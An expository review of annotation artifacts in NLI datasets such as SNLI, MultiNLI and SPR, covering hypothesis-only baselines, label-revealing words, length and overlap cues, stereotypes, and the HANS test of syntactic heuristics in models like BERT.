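The hypothesis-only classifier beat the majority baseline on six of the ten benchmarks. On SPR, it also beat the best published system, which had access to the premises and scored 80.6%. SPR's hypotheses describe someone's part in an event, as in "The judge was aware of the dismissing." A reader who knows what judges do can often guess whether a statement like this is true.

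Tsuchiya suspected that human writers made it possible to predict labels without the premise. SNLI and SICK have similar vocabularies, but people wrote SNLI's hypotheses freely, while rules produced SICK's sentences. The large gains on both datasets with hypotheses elicited from people fit this explanation. The gain on SPR doesn't, because a program made its hypotheses by filling in templates. Poliak and colleagues saw no general trend by how the datasets were constructed.

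How SNLI compares with SPR also depends on how one measures the gain over the majority baseline. The hypothesis-only classifier's accuracy was double the baseline's on SNLI and only a third higher on SPR, but SPR's baseline was already at 65%, which left less room for improvement. Measured by the share of the baseline's errors it eliminated, the classifier gained more on SPR (61%) than on SNLI (53%).

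The datasets with a gain differ from those without one more clearly in size than in how they were built. The four with no gain are also the four smallest, with at most about 10,000 pairs each. A neural network may need more examples than that to learn weak clues, so its failure on these four is not good evidence that their hypotheses contain none.

One hypothesis in DPR says that people raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves. A human reader can see that this is a bad reason to keep a dog, and so could probably label the hypothesis without the premise. Poliak and colleagues expected their hypothesis-only classifier to do well on DPR, since each hypothesis repeats nearly everything in its premise. The classifier did no better than chance. The best published system with access to both sentences also did no better, scoring 49.5%, so these models were too weak for the task with or without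 the premise.

A dataset can also pass the test and still have shortcuts that use both sentences, as SICK does with word overlap.

### What the premise adds to the lexicalised classifier

The lexicalised classifier's 78.2% on SNLI is 43.9 points above the majority baseline. FastText gained 32.7 points, about three quarters as much, from the words and two-word sequences of the hypothesis alone. The lexicalised classifier also has these features, so it could have reached most of its accuracy without the premise. In the dog example, it may not need to connect "dogs" with "animals", because "animals" in a hypothesis already suggests entailment.

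The remaining 11 points understate how much the premise helps, since overlap and length, which depend on it, gained 16 points on their own. Many pairs can evidently be solved in more than one way, so the premise adds less once the classifier has the hypothesis's words.

### Replacing the majority baseline

Bowman and colleagues used the majority baseline to indicate how difficult the task was. Poliak and colleagues argue that this baseline makes results look better than they are, and that anyone testing a model on SNLI or MultiNLI should also report the score of a version given only the hypotheses. The best SNLI system they list scored 89.3%, 55 points above the majority baseline but only 20 above their hypothesis-only classifier.

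In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact pretrained encoder, on SNLI twice. It scored 89.4% with both the premise and the hypothesis, and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone. He concludes that 61.6% should be the baseline, and that any score between 33.3% and 61.6% probably comes from spurious correlations.

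The hypothesis-only score measures how well a system could do without the premise. Beating it is a sensible standard of proof, but a system that scores lower may still have used the premise. A program that correctly worked out a third of the pairs and guessed the rest at random would score about 56%. It would be doing some real inference, although its score alone couldn't show this.

Another practical difficulty is that a hypothesis-only score, unlike the majority baseline, depends partly on how well the classifier finds clues.

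### Weak and strong classifiers

Researchers have trained many kinds of classifier on SNLI's hypotheses alone. In *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022) used RoBERTa and scored 4.9 points higher than fastText. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) compared BERT with Naive Bayes.

| Classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses | Accuracy |
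|---|---|
| ELECTRA-Small (Román Jaimes) | 61.6% |
| Naive Bayes (Tsuchiya) | 63.3% |
| fastText (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0% |
| InferSent (Poliak and colleagues) | 69.0% |
| RoBERTa (Kavumba and colleagues) | 71.9% |
| BERT (Proebsting and Poliak) | 72% |

The studies differ in their training and test data, so small gaps in this table mean little. Proebsting and Poliak's comparison is fairer because they trained both classifiers on the same 134,000 pairs, about a quarter of SNLI. Naive Bayes got 64% and BERT got 72%. BERT's hypothesis-only score is just six points below the score of the lexicalised classifier, which also used the premise.

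A hypothesis-only score is therefore a lower limit on how accurately labels can be predicted from the hypotheses alone. Testing only a weak classifier may make a dataset seem to have fewer shortcuts than it does. Pretraining doesn't guarantee a strong classifier, since ELECTRA-Small did slightly worse than Naive Bayes.

However, a strong classifier's success is harder to interpret. When Naive Bayes succeeds, the clues must lie in how often particular words occur with each label. BERT could also use word order, or general knowledge from pretraining about which situations are likely. Some of its extra accuracy may come from recognising that a hypothesis is implausible under almost any premise, rather than from recognising the habits of the people who wrote the dataset. It makes sense to run both kinds of classifier, because comparing them gives some idea of how obvious the clues are.

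### Recent audits

The hypothesis-only baseline has become a common check on new NLI datasets, and researchers have adapted it to other tasks. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) audits a collection of fake news using probes that it describes as direct analogues of this baseline. One of the probes uses only metadata.

*Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* recast five Hebrew datasets as NLI pairs and used a hypothesis-only classifier to check them during construction. The researchers made contradictions by editing true hypotheses according to rules, such as replacing a number or a name. They dropped six rules, including one that negated the verb, because the classifier could tell the edited sentences from entailments without seeing the premise.

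They then trained a weak and a strong classifier on the same number of hypotheses from each dataset, 1,900 per label, so that dataset size couldn't explain the differences. The weak one used word frequencies, and the strong one was a pretrained multilingual encoder. Chance accuracy was 33.3%, with a margin of error of 3.6 points.

| Dataset | Weak classifier | Strong classifier |
|---|---|---|
| HEntailment, the new dataset | 40.7% | 42.4% |
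| LCHAIM, translated from English | 43.5% | 46.6% |
| HebNLI, translated from MultiNLI | 47.0% | 57.8% |

HEntailment's hypotheses still contain some information about the labels, but less than HebNLI's do. The choice of classifier barely affects the score on HEntailment but changes the score on HebNLI by almost 11 points. Using only the weak classifier would have greatly underestimated how much of HebNLI can be solved from the hypotheses. The high score on HebNLI also suggests that many of MultiNLI's clues survive machine translation.

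Other audits use a more lenient standard for calling a dataset clean. Shaik, Sadat and colleagues (2025), in *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference*, collected sentence pairs from papers in psychology, engineering and public health. For three of the four labels, they looked for neighbouring sentences in which the second began with a linking phrase, such as "However" for a contrast or "Therefore" for a conclusion. They deleted the phrase, and human annotators checked the label. For the fourth label, neutral, they paired sentences that weren't next to each other.

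Shaik and colleagues then trained RoBERTa and SciBERT, an encoder pretrained on scientific text, on similar sentence pairs from computer science papers. Given both sentences, the models scored about 78% on macro-F1, a measure that averages performance over the labels. Given only the second sentence, the hypothesis, they scored 54.6% and 56.5%. Shaik and colleagues take this drop as evidence that the dataset has no hypothesis-only artifacts.

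The drop shows that the first sentence matters for many pairs. But the four labels are equally common, so random guessing would score about 25%, and the second sentence alone yields more than twice that. The dataset therefore fails the standard that Poliak and colleagues proposed. SNLI would pass the more lenient test, since its full-input models also do far better than hypothesis-only ones. *ESNLIR* (2025) uses similar reasoning to conclude that a Spanish dataset largely lacks artifacts, because models that saw only the first sentence scored about 25 points below the full models.

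A better defence of the scientific dataset is that scientists wrote its sentences for their own papers, so the clues in them may reflect how people ordinarily signal a contrast. For example, the second sentence of one pair says that the effectiveness of something "has not been explored". It originally began with "However", and it still sounds like the second half of a contrast without that word. This also helps explain why the clues carry over from computer science to psychology. They are not annotation artifacts in the sense that SNLI's are, but they still let a classifier find the label without comparing the sentences.

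Some audits prompt a model with the hypotheses alone, without training it on the dataset. In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) built a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures with hypotheses written by GPT-5.2, and native speakers checked the pairs. Hypotheses written by a language model need a strict test, since Proebsting and Poliak found that BERT could correctly label 86–96% of those written by earlier models without the premise. Chomphooyod and colleagues instead prompted two language models with only the hypotheses. The models got F1 scores of 21–29%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing, and the researchers took this as evidence that the dataset is robust.

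An untrained model has had no chance to learn which clues go with which labels in this dataset, so its failure is weak evidence about whether those clues exist. The score is also misleading because a model that always answered "neutral", a reasonable response when the premise is missing, would get an F1 of only about 17% on balanced labels. A low score may therefore just mean that the models mostly answered "neutral" instead of guessing.

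The same paper reports a rule that labels hypotheses by length alone, with the longest as entailments and the shortest as neutral. It scored 39.0% on the normal part of the dataset and 54.0% on the part meant to be harder. Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute the higher figure to the large number of entailments in the harder part. That may be correct, but the rule should then be compared with the majority baseline for that part, which could be well above a third. A classifier trained on the hypotheses alone would be a much better test of whether the dataset is robust, because it could learn to use their words as well as their length.

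## Which words and sentence patterns give the label away?

A classifier that sees only SNLI's hypotheses gets about two thirds of the labels right, so the hypotheses must contain clues to the label. Many of these clues are annotation artifacts, patterns that correlate with the label because of how people wrote the dataset and not because of the task itself. Researchers have found most of them by counting words.

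### Two ways to score a word

Poliak and colleagues scored each word by how often a hypothesis that contains it has a particular label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word).

With three equally common labels, a word that has nothing to do with the label should score about 0.33 for each of them.

Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

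PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ].

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero when a word and a label are unrelated, and positive when they occur together more often than they would by chance. It equals the logarithm of the ratio p(label | word) / p(label), so when the labels are equally common, PMI and p(label | word) rank words in the same order.

Both also have the same trouble with rare words. The counts in this table are invented, and the logarithms are natural ones.

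| Word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Probability of entailment | PMI with entailment | PMI after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| furniture | 1,600 | 250 | 150 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| accordion | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.03 |
| holding | 4,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

"Furniture" occurs 2,000 times, 1,600 of them in entailments, so its probability of entailment is 0.80. Its PMI with entailment is log(0.80 / 0.333), or 0.88. "Accordion" scores higher on both measures because all four of its occurrences are in entailments, but that could easily be a coincidence.

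Gururangan and colleagues therefore applied add-100 smoothing, which adds 100 imaginary occurrences of every word under every label. With smoothing, "accordion" has 104 of its 304 occurrences in entailments, barely more than a third, and its PMI drops to 0.03. "Furniture" has 1,700 of its 2,300 occurrences in entailments and keeps a PMI of 0.80. The 300 imaginary occurrences far outnumber the four real ones of "accordion" but make little difference to a word with thousands.

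Poliak and colleagues instead left out words that occurred fewer than five times and sorted the highest-scoring remaining words by frequency. Five is a low minimum, because a word with five occurrences and no link to any label has a 1 in 81 chance of appearing under the same label every time. A thousand such words would produce about twelve perfect scores by luck. One word on their list, "opposing", scores 1.00 from exactly five occurrences.

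*Competency Problems* (2021) uses a significance test, which asks how surprising a word's score would be if the word had no link to the label. For a word with *n* occurrences and a score of *p*, the test statistic is

z = (p − 1/3) / √(1/3 × 2/3 / n).

In the invented example, "holding" is only weakly associated with entailment, so its PMI is close to zero. But it occurs 10,000 times, so its z is about 14, far too high for a coincidence. When the researchers ran this test on every word in SNLI, they found many words with weak but reliable links to a label, which PMI misses because it favors the strongest clues.

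### Typical words for each label

One SNLI caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. Gururangan and colleagues use its three hypotheses to illustrate the most common patterns:

- **Entailment:** The dock has "at least three people" on it.
- **Neutral:** The woman sells the sticks "to help provide for her family".
- **Contradiction:** She is "not taking money" for them.

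Entailed hypotheses tend to be vague. They often use words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which workers probably wrote in place of words like "dog", "guitar" and "beach". Workers also replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least", and used "person" or "human" where the caption gave someone's sex. A vague hypothesis is a safe way to write something true because it rules out less than the caption does.

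A neutral hypothesis needs a detail that the caption neither confirms nor contradicts. Many workers added an adjective ("tall", "sad") or a superlative ("first", "favorite"). Others gave a reason or purpose, using "because" or a phrase like "to help provide for her family". Words such as "birthday", "vacation" and "winning" also suggest a neutral label, since they add a backstory that the caption rarely confirms.

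Contradictions often contain a negative word such as "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Others use a word that conflicts with many captions. Poliak and colleagues list ten contradiction words, including "sleeping" (0.88), "asleep" (0.91) and "sleeps" (0.95). Saying that someone is asleep contradicts almost any caption that describes a person doing something. "Naked" similarly contradicts any mention of clothing. "Cat" (0.84) is probably common in contradictions because so many of the photos show dogs.

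Proebsting and Poliak later recalculated these scores on a larger sample of SNLI. Ten words appear on both lists of top clues. The number of occurrences is in brackets.

| Label | Word | Poliak and colleagues | Proebsting and Poliak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | least | 0.90 (10) | 0.92 (78) |
| Entailment | Humans | 0.88 (8) | 0.95 (128) |
| Entailment | activity | 0.86 (7) | 0.83 (47) |
| Neutral | tall | 0.93 (44) | 0.85 (418) |
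| Neutral | win | 0.88 (16) | 0.86 (140) |
| Neutral | owner | 0.87 (15) | 0.83 (284) |
| Neutral | birthday | 0.85 (20) | 0.83 (227) |
| Contradiction | Nobody | 1.00 (52) | 0.93 (592) |
| Contradiction | asleep | 0.91 (43) | 0.83 (523) |
| Contradiction | sleeping | 0.88 (108) | 0.84 (1,747) |

Eight of the ten scores are lower in the larger sample. This is expected, because the highest scores in a small sample are partly luck. The clues are real, but their scores in the smaller sample are somewhat too high.

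Combinations of words can give the label away more reliably than single words. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) searched for patterns of up to three words, allowing gaps between them. In SNLI's training set, 79% of hypotheses containing "outdoors" are entailments, compared with 96% of four-word sentences like "A man is outdoors." Hypotheses containing "A human" are also entailments 96% of the time. When one word separates "A" and "human", 94% are neutral, presumably because that word is often an adjective such as "tall", which adds a detail.

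Liu and colleagues then trained classifiers on these clues alone. Classifiers using single words reached 60.2% accuracy on SNLI and 49.8% on MultiNLI. With patterns of several words, accuracy was 64.4% and 52.9%. The single words therefore already contain most of what a classifier can learn from the patterns.

### Length and copied words

Hypothesis length is also a clue. Gururangan and colleagues measured it in tokens, which are roughly words and punctuation marks. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailments. Guessing from length at these extremes would be right about half the time, compared with a third by chance.

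Entailments are short partly because some workers wrote them by deleting words from the caption. In SNLI, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise for 8.8% of entailments, but for only 0.2% of neutral and contradictory hypotheses. Since the labels are about equally common, a hypothesis made up entirely of premise words is an entailment roughly 96% of the time. A hypothesis-only classifier can't check for copied words, but it can detect that the sentence is short.

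### Why workers wrote this way

Most of these patterns save workers effort. SNLI's roughly 2,500 workers wrote over 200 hypotheses each on average, and a formula like "The man is sleeping" takes less thought than a new idea for every caption. Bowman and colleagues include that sentence among their randomly chosen examples, as a contradiction of a caption about a man inspecting a uniform. They observed that workers kept hypotheses about as short as they could while still making the label clear. After seeing a few cases of workers reusing one sentence for many captions, they warned against it. Poliak and colleagues point out that nothing in the task encouraged workers to write less obvious contradictions.

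The source of the premises also matters. Captions of personal photos often describe people doing things outdoors, which explains why "outdoors" is so often true and "sleeping" so often false. It probably also explains why "tv", "couch" and "in bed" suggest contradiction, since they place the scene indoors.

Photo captions don't produce strong clues by themselves. MPE, one of the datasets on which the hypothesis-only classifier gained nothing, uses captions from the same collection as SNLI. Its hypotheses are simplified captions of the same photo or a different one, and people labelled them only afterwards. Poliak and colleagues found that the most revealing words in MPE mostly score between 0.50 and 0.67. "Sitting", the most frequent of them, scores only 0.51 for contradiction. This suggests that give-away words come more from asking people to write a sentence for a given label than from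 the subject matter.

Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the example in the instructions also influenced the workers. For the caption about two dogs running through a field, the entailed hypothesis contains "animals" and "outdoors" and drops the number, the neutral one adds a purpose ("to catch a stick"), and the contradiction puts the pets on a couch. All these patterns recur throughout SNLI.

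Proebsting and Poliak provide some evidence for this explanation, although their writers were language models. They gave three models the SNLI instructions and had each one write hypotheses for the same captions. Words from the example reappeared under the same labels. In Mistral's sentences, "there", the first word of the entailed example, scored 0.99 for entailment, and "couch" scored 0.91 for contradiction. In Llama's sentences, "catch" scored 0.95 for neutral. "There" is not among the top clues in the human-written sentences, so the models probably copied from the example more than people did.

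The models relied on stock opposites even more heavily than the workers did. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the training hypotheses GPT-4 wrote.

### What changes in MultiNLI

The writing task for MultiNLI was almost the same, but its premises aren't photo captions, and Williams and colleagues gave workers different examples for different genres. Clues that occur in both datasets therefore probably come from the task of writing a sentence for a label, and clues found only in SNLI from its captions or its dog example. (Because both changed at once, the comparison can't separate the effect of the captions from that of the example.)

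In MultiNLI, vague words like "some", "something" and "various" replace SNLI's "outdoors" and "animal" among the top entailment words. In both datasets, "because" is a sign of neutral and negative words are a sign of contradiction.

The signs of entailment are much weaker in MultiNLI. The best single word that Liu and colleagues found for it, "Several", predicts it correctly only 55% of the time. Contradiction is still easy to spot in some sentences. "None" predicts it correctly 85% of the time, and "There are no" does so 92% of the time.

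Negation is also far more common in MultiNLI, appearing in 31% of its development pairs compared with 5% of SNLI's. Williams and colleagues found that 48% of the MultiNLI pairs with negation are contradictions. This link is weaker than the scores for "None" or "There are no" suggest, probably because their count includes negations in the premise.

Length predicts the label less well in MultiNLI than in SNLI, and the longest examples favor a different label. Williams and colleagues tagged 5% of MultiNLI pairs as having more than 20 words, and the most common label among these is entailment, at 42%. The tag presumably refers to the hypothesis, since the average premise is longer than that. MultiNLI's workers also copied less from the premise. Only 0.9% of its hypotheses are premises with some words deleted, compared with 2.5% in SNLI.

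### Stereotypes

When a caption says little about the people in a photo, workers have to invent details, which often follow stereotypes. Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, measured this in SNLI using pointwise mutual information (PMI) between words in the premise and words in the hypothesis. Captions that mention women are associated with hypotheses about gossip, husbands and hairdressers, while captions that mention men are associated with hypotheses about supervisors, contractors and engineers.

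These associations seem to be strongest in neutral hypotheses. Rudinger and colleagues suggest that this is because workers are free to write anything that might be true. One worker read a caption about Muslim worshippers marching towards Mecca and wrote the neutral hypothesis that they were terrorists. When a caption gave a person's race or nationality, workers often wrote a contradiction by just replacing it with another one.

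The evidence of stereotypes is clearest for gender. Rudinger and colleagues found weaker patterns for race, ethnicity and nationality, but they caution that gender may be easier to see in photos and that some groups may appear too rarely for the statistics to detect a stereotype. Proebsting and Poliak found similar gender associations in hypotheses written by language models, which linked women with baking and shopping and men with football and suits.

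Unlike a word such as "nobody", a stereotype links the hypothesis to the premise, so a hypothesis-only classifier can't detect all of it. It can still learn that a hypothesis about someone's husband or job is probably a guess, and therefore neutral.

### Bad grammar and general knowledge

Two of the datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested have a different kind of clue. In FN+, a program made each hypothesis by replacing one word of the premise. For example, it might change "That is the way the system works" to "That is the way the framework works", which is an entailment. When the replacement doesn't preserve the meaning, the pair is labelled "not entailed", and some of these hypotheses are ungrammatical, such as "That is the way the system creations".

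FN+ has few common words that give the label away, so Poliak and colleagues wondered whether their classifier had learned to detect bad grammar. They checked the grammar of 200 hypotheses by hand, 50 for each combination of correct and predicted label. The table shows the share that were grammatical.

| Correct label | Classifier predicted "entailed" | Classifier predicted "not entailed" |
|---|---|---|
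| Entailed | 88% | 68% |
| Not entailed | 38% | 20% |

Grammatical sentences are much more common among the entailments, so grammar is a clue to the label. The classifier's predictions also correlate with grammaticality. Whichever label was correct, the sentences it classified as "entailed" were grammatical about 20 percentage points more often than those it classified as "not entailed". This doesn't prove that the classifier used grammar, since it may have responded to something that tends to go with bad grammar, such as unusual word combinations.

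Bad grammar is clearly an artifact, because it comes from the program that replaced the words. The patterns in SPR are harder to classify as artifacts. Some SPR hypotheses state that a participant in an event was sentient. The classifier correctly accepted this for "Experts" and "Mr. Falls" and rejected it for "The campaign", but it failed on expressions like "Some" and "Each side", which don't reveal what sort of thing they refer to.

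The classifier beat the majority baseline by a large margin on properties that depend on what the participant is. It scored 88.7% on hypotheses about whether a participant was aware of the event, compared with 59.9% for the baseline. On hypotheses about whether the participant moved, it scored 93.5%, only slightly above the baseline's 93.2%, which left little room for improvement.

Poliak and colleagues describe this as a different category of bias, one that is not strictly wrong as language understanding. That seems right, since experts are sentient no matter who writes the text. By contrast, a Stanford course handout classifies the link between negation and contradiction as an artifact, even though people naturally use negation to contradict each other. The reason given is that one could build a dataset in which negation goes with the other labels without confusing human readers. For instance,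 "The street is empty" entails "Nobody is in the street." It would be much harder to build a natural dataset in which experts are usually not sentient.

So the knowledge that makes SPR easy is probably not an artifact, but it is still a problem for a benchmark meant to test inference. Poliak and colleagues cite an earlier proposal by Glickman and colleagues, under which a premise entails a hypothesis only if it makes the hypothesis more likely to be true. By this standard, no premise entails that Paris is the capital of France, because that is already certain. Similarly, a premise can hardly make it more likely that experts are sentient. A classifier that labels these hypotheses correctly has learned something true about the world, but its success is no evidence that it can work out what follows from a premise.

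### Many weak clues

Most of the give-away words are rare, so lists of them can make the problem look simpler than it is. Gururangan and colleagues report how often the five words most strongly linked to contradiction occur in contradictory hypotheses. In SNLI the figures range from 0.1% to 3.2%, so at most 6.2% of the contradictions contain any of the five. In MultiNLI, at most 18.2% do.

Proebsting and Poliak trained a Naive Bayes classifier on SNLI's hypotheses using only the ten most informative words, and it barely beat the majority baseline. With all the words, it reached 64% accuracy. On the hypotheses written by language models, ten words were enough for more than 60%, so a few words in those datasets are very strong clues to the label, while SNLI's clues are weaker and spread over many words.

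Weak clues add up quickly. Suppose a hypothesis contains three words, each twice as common in contradictions as under either of the other labels. Any one alone would make contradiction only 50% likely. Naive Bayes multiplies their effects, so together they favour contradiction over each of the other labels by 8 to 1, making it 80% likely. A classifier can predict a label with fairly high confidence even when no single word would strike a human reader as a giveaway.

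## Do models assume that shared words mean entailment?

A model that reads both sentences can compare them, most crudely by checking whether the premise contains all the hypothesis's words. In SNLI, about 96% of the pairs that pass this check are entailments. But the check gives the wrong answer when the premise is "A dog bit a man" and the hypothesis is "A man bit a dog."

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MultiNLI relied on rules like this one. They built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), on which the rules give the right label for only half of the pairs.

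### Three heuristics

HANS targets three heuristics, or rules of thumb. The lexical overlap heuristic treats a hypothesis as entailed if all its words occur in the premise, in any order. The subsequence heuristic requires the hypothesis to be an unbroken run of words from the premise. The constituent heuristic also requires that run to be a constituent, meaning a complete phrase or clause in the premise.

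| Heuristic | Gives the right answer | Gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

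A constituent of the premise is an unbroken run of words, and such a run contains only words from the premise. Each heuristic is therefore a special case of the one before it, so a model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic will get all three pairs in the last column wrong.

In the second row, the words "the lawyer danced" are adjacent but do not form a constituent. "The lawyer" belongs to the phrase "near the lawyer", and the subject of "danced" is the senator. In the third row, "the actor slept" is a complete clause in both premises. "Before" implies that the actor slept, but "if" does not.

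### Why MultiNLI encourages them

McCoy and colleagues counted how many of MultiNLI's training pairs fit each heuristic. Each row of the table includes the pairs in the rows below it.

| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

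Even the 261 exceptions may do little to stop a model from learning the overlap heuristic. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these by learning a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise contains a negation. The other 128 include "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency", which does not entail "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency."

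All these numbers are tiny for a training set of 392,702 pairs. A model that got all 261 exceptions wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point in training accuracy, so training does almost nothing to correct the heuristic. But the 2,158 supporting pairs are also few, so models may learn the heuristic partly from pairs with incomplete overlap. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found in *UNMASK* that sharing more than about half of the words is also associated with entailment in MultiNLI.

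McCoy and colleagues expect the same imbalance in any NLI dataset that crowdworkers write in this way. It also appears in data written by a language model. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) trained Llama-2-7B to write pairs in the style of MultiNLI and collected 1.8 million. The hypothesis used only words from the premise in 3.9% of the generated entailments, compared with 1.6% in MultiNLI. About 92% of the generated pairs with such complete overlap were entailments, compared with 90% in MultiNLI.

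### How HANS is built

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates that produce entailed pairs and five that produce pairs without entailment. One template has the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" and the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]", as in "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran." The researchers generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for 10,000 per heuristic and 30,000 in total.

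They also kept the three groups separate, so no hypothesis in the lexical overlap group is an unbroken run of words from its premise, and none in the subsequence group is a constituent of its premise.

Two controls remove other explanations for a model's answers:

- Swapping the nouns in "The student read the book" gives "The book read the student", which a model could reject just because it is absurd. McCoy and colleagues therefore chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order.
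- "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model can't be expected to know this if it has only ever seen "believed" followed by a person. Every verb they used occurs at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set in each construction that matters.

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction is unclear for many of its pairs. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, but most readers would assume otherwise. A "neutral" or "contradiction" answer from a model trained on three labels counts as non-entailment.

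A model that follows the heuristics perfectly gets every entailed pair right and every non-entailed pair wrong. Its overall accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing, so accuracy on the non-entailed half is more informative than overall accuracy.

### What four models did in 2019

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI: the decomposable attention model, ESIM, SPINN and BERT, which was then among the best on that dataset. SPINN combines phrases by following a syntax tree supplied with the sentence.

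| Model | MultiNLI test set | HANS, not entailed: overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

On the entailed pairs, the same models scored between 93% and 100%. They answered "entailment" to nearly everything in HANS.

BERT's few successes came mostly from certain templates. It scored 0% on subject-object swaps such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators." It also scored 0% on passives such as "The senators were helped by the managers", which does not entail that the senators helped the managers.

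BERT correctly labelled 39% of the conjunction pairs that were not entailments, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" paired with "The actor saw the doctor." But it also rejected 23% of the conjunction pairs that were entailments, so part of the 39% reflects a general tendency to reject such pairs.

BERT did better on clauses that follow "if" or "unless". It correctly rejected about half of the pairs that infer such a clause, while accepting all the pairs that infer a clause following a word like "because", so it had evidently learned something about these words. But it always accepted the main clause of a conditional, which is uncertain too. For example, from "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned", it concluded that the doctors resigned.

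HANS is also hard for people. In tests by McCoy and colleagues, Mechanical Turk workers averaged 76% and three linguists averaged 97%. An earlier study had found that Mechanical Turk workers scored 92% on MultiNLI. The 76% covers only the 95 workers who passed some very easy control questions. Another 105 failed at least one, so a typical worker would probably have done worse.

Some sentences in the HANS test are known to mislead readers. In an earlier experiment, some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said afterwards that Jerry had played the violin. But the workers who took the HANS test were about as accurate on entailed pairs (75%) as on non-entailed pairs (77%). The models' mistakes were almost all non-entailed pairs labelled as entailed, which suggests a different cause.

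### Training on similar examples

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to MultiNLI's training set, an increase of about 8%. After this training, BERT and ESIM labeled almost all of HANS correctly, and their accuracy on MultiNLI rose slightly. The decomposable attention model still scored only 26% on the non-entailed overlap pairs, as one would expect, since it doesn't represent word order.

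A model could do this by memorising the templates. To check, the researchers repeated the training five times, leaving out six of the thirty templates each time, and tested the models on those six. These are some of BERT's results.

| Type of pair left out of training | Not entailed | Entailed |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | 97% | 100% |
| Adverbs ("probably", "certainly") | 84% | 96% |
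| Clauses after "unless" or "because" | 100% | 3% |
| Passives | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows show real progress, because BERT distinguished the entailed pairs from the others without training on either template. The 100% in the third row is misleading, because BERT rejected almost every pair of this type, including those with "because", which it had accepted before the extra training.

Two versions of BERT learned to associate a label with the passive form without identifying who did what. One was trained on entailed passives and the other on non-entailed ones, and each gave every passive in the test the label it had seen for passives in training.

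McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on sentences from Dasgupta and colleagues' *Evaluating compositionality in sentence embeddings* (2018). These involve comparisons, which HANS does not cover. For example, if a cat is not nastier than a dog, it doesn't follow that the dog is not nastier than the cat. The extra training raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Most HANS sentences are short, which may explain the difference.

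### Is the data or the architecture to blame?

The problem comes partly from MultiNLI's training set. BERT does well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require finding the subject of a sentence, so it has information about subjects and objects. McCoy and colleagues argue that MultiNLI doesn't show clearly how this information relates to inference. The success of the extra training also fits this explanation, since it changed the data but not the architecture.

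Zhang and Pavlick provide a more direct demonstration with Llama-2-7B. They selected training pairs so that every entailment had complete overlap and no other pair did. As training went on, the model's accuracy on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs fell towards zero. (Ordinary generated pairs, which have a weaker version of the same bias, did not consistently make the model worse.)

Architecture also matters. SPINN did better than ESIM and the decomposable attention model on subsequences and constituents, although all three were trained on the same MultiNLI pairs. MultiNLI therefore contains some evidence against the heuristics, and a model with syntax trees can use it. BERT's advantage is harder to explain because BERT differs from the other three models in both architecture and pretraining.

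Chance also plays a large part in whether a model assumes that shared words mean entailment. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI's development set, but their scores on HANS's subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

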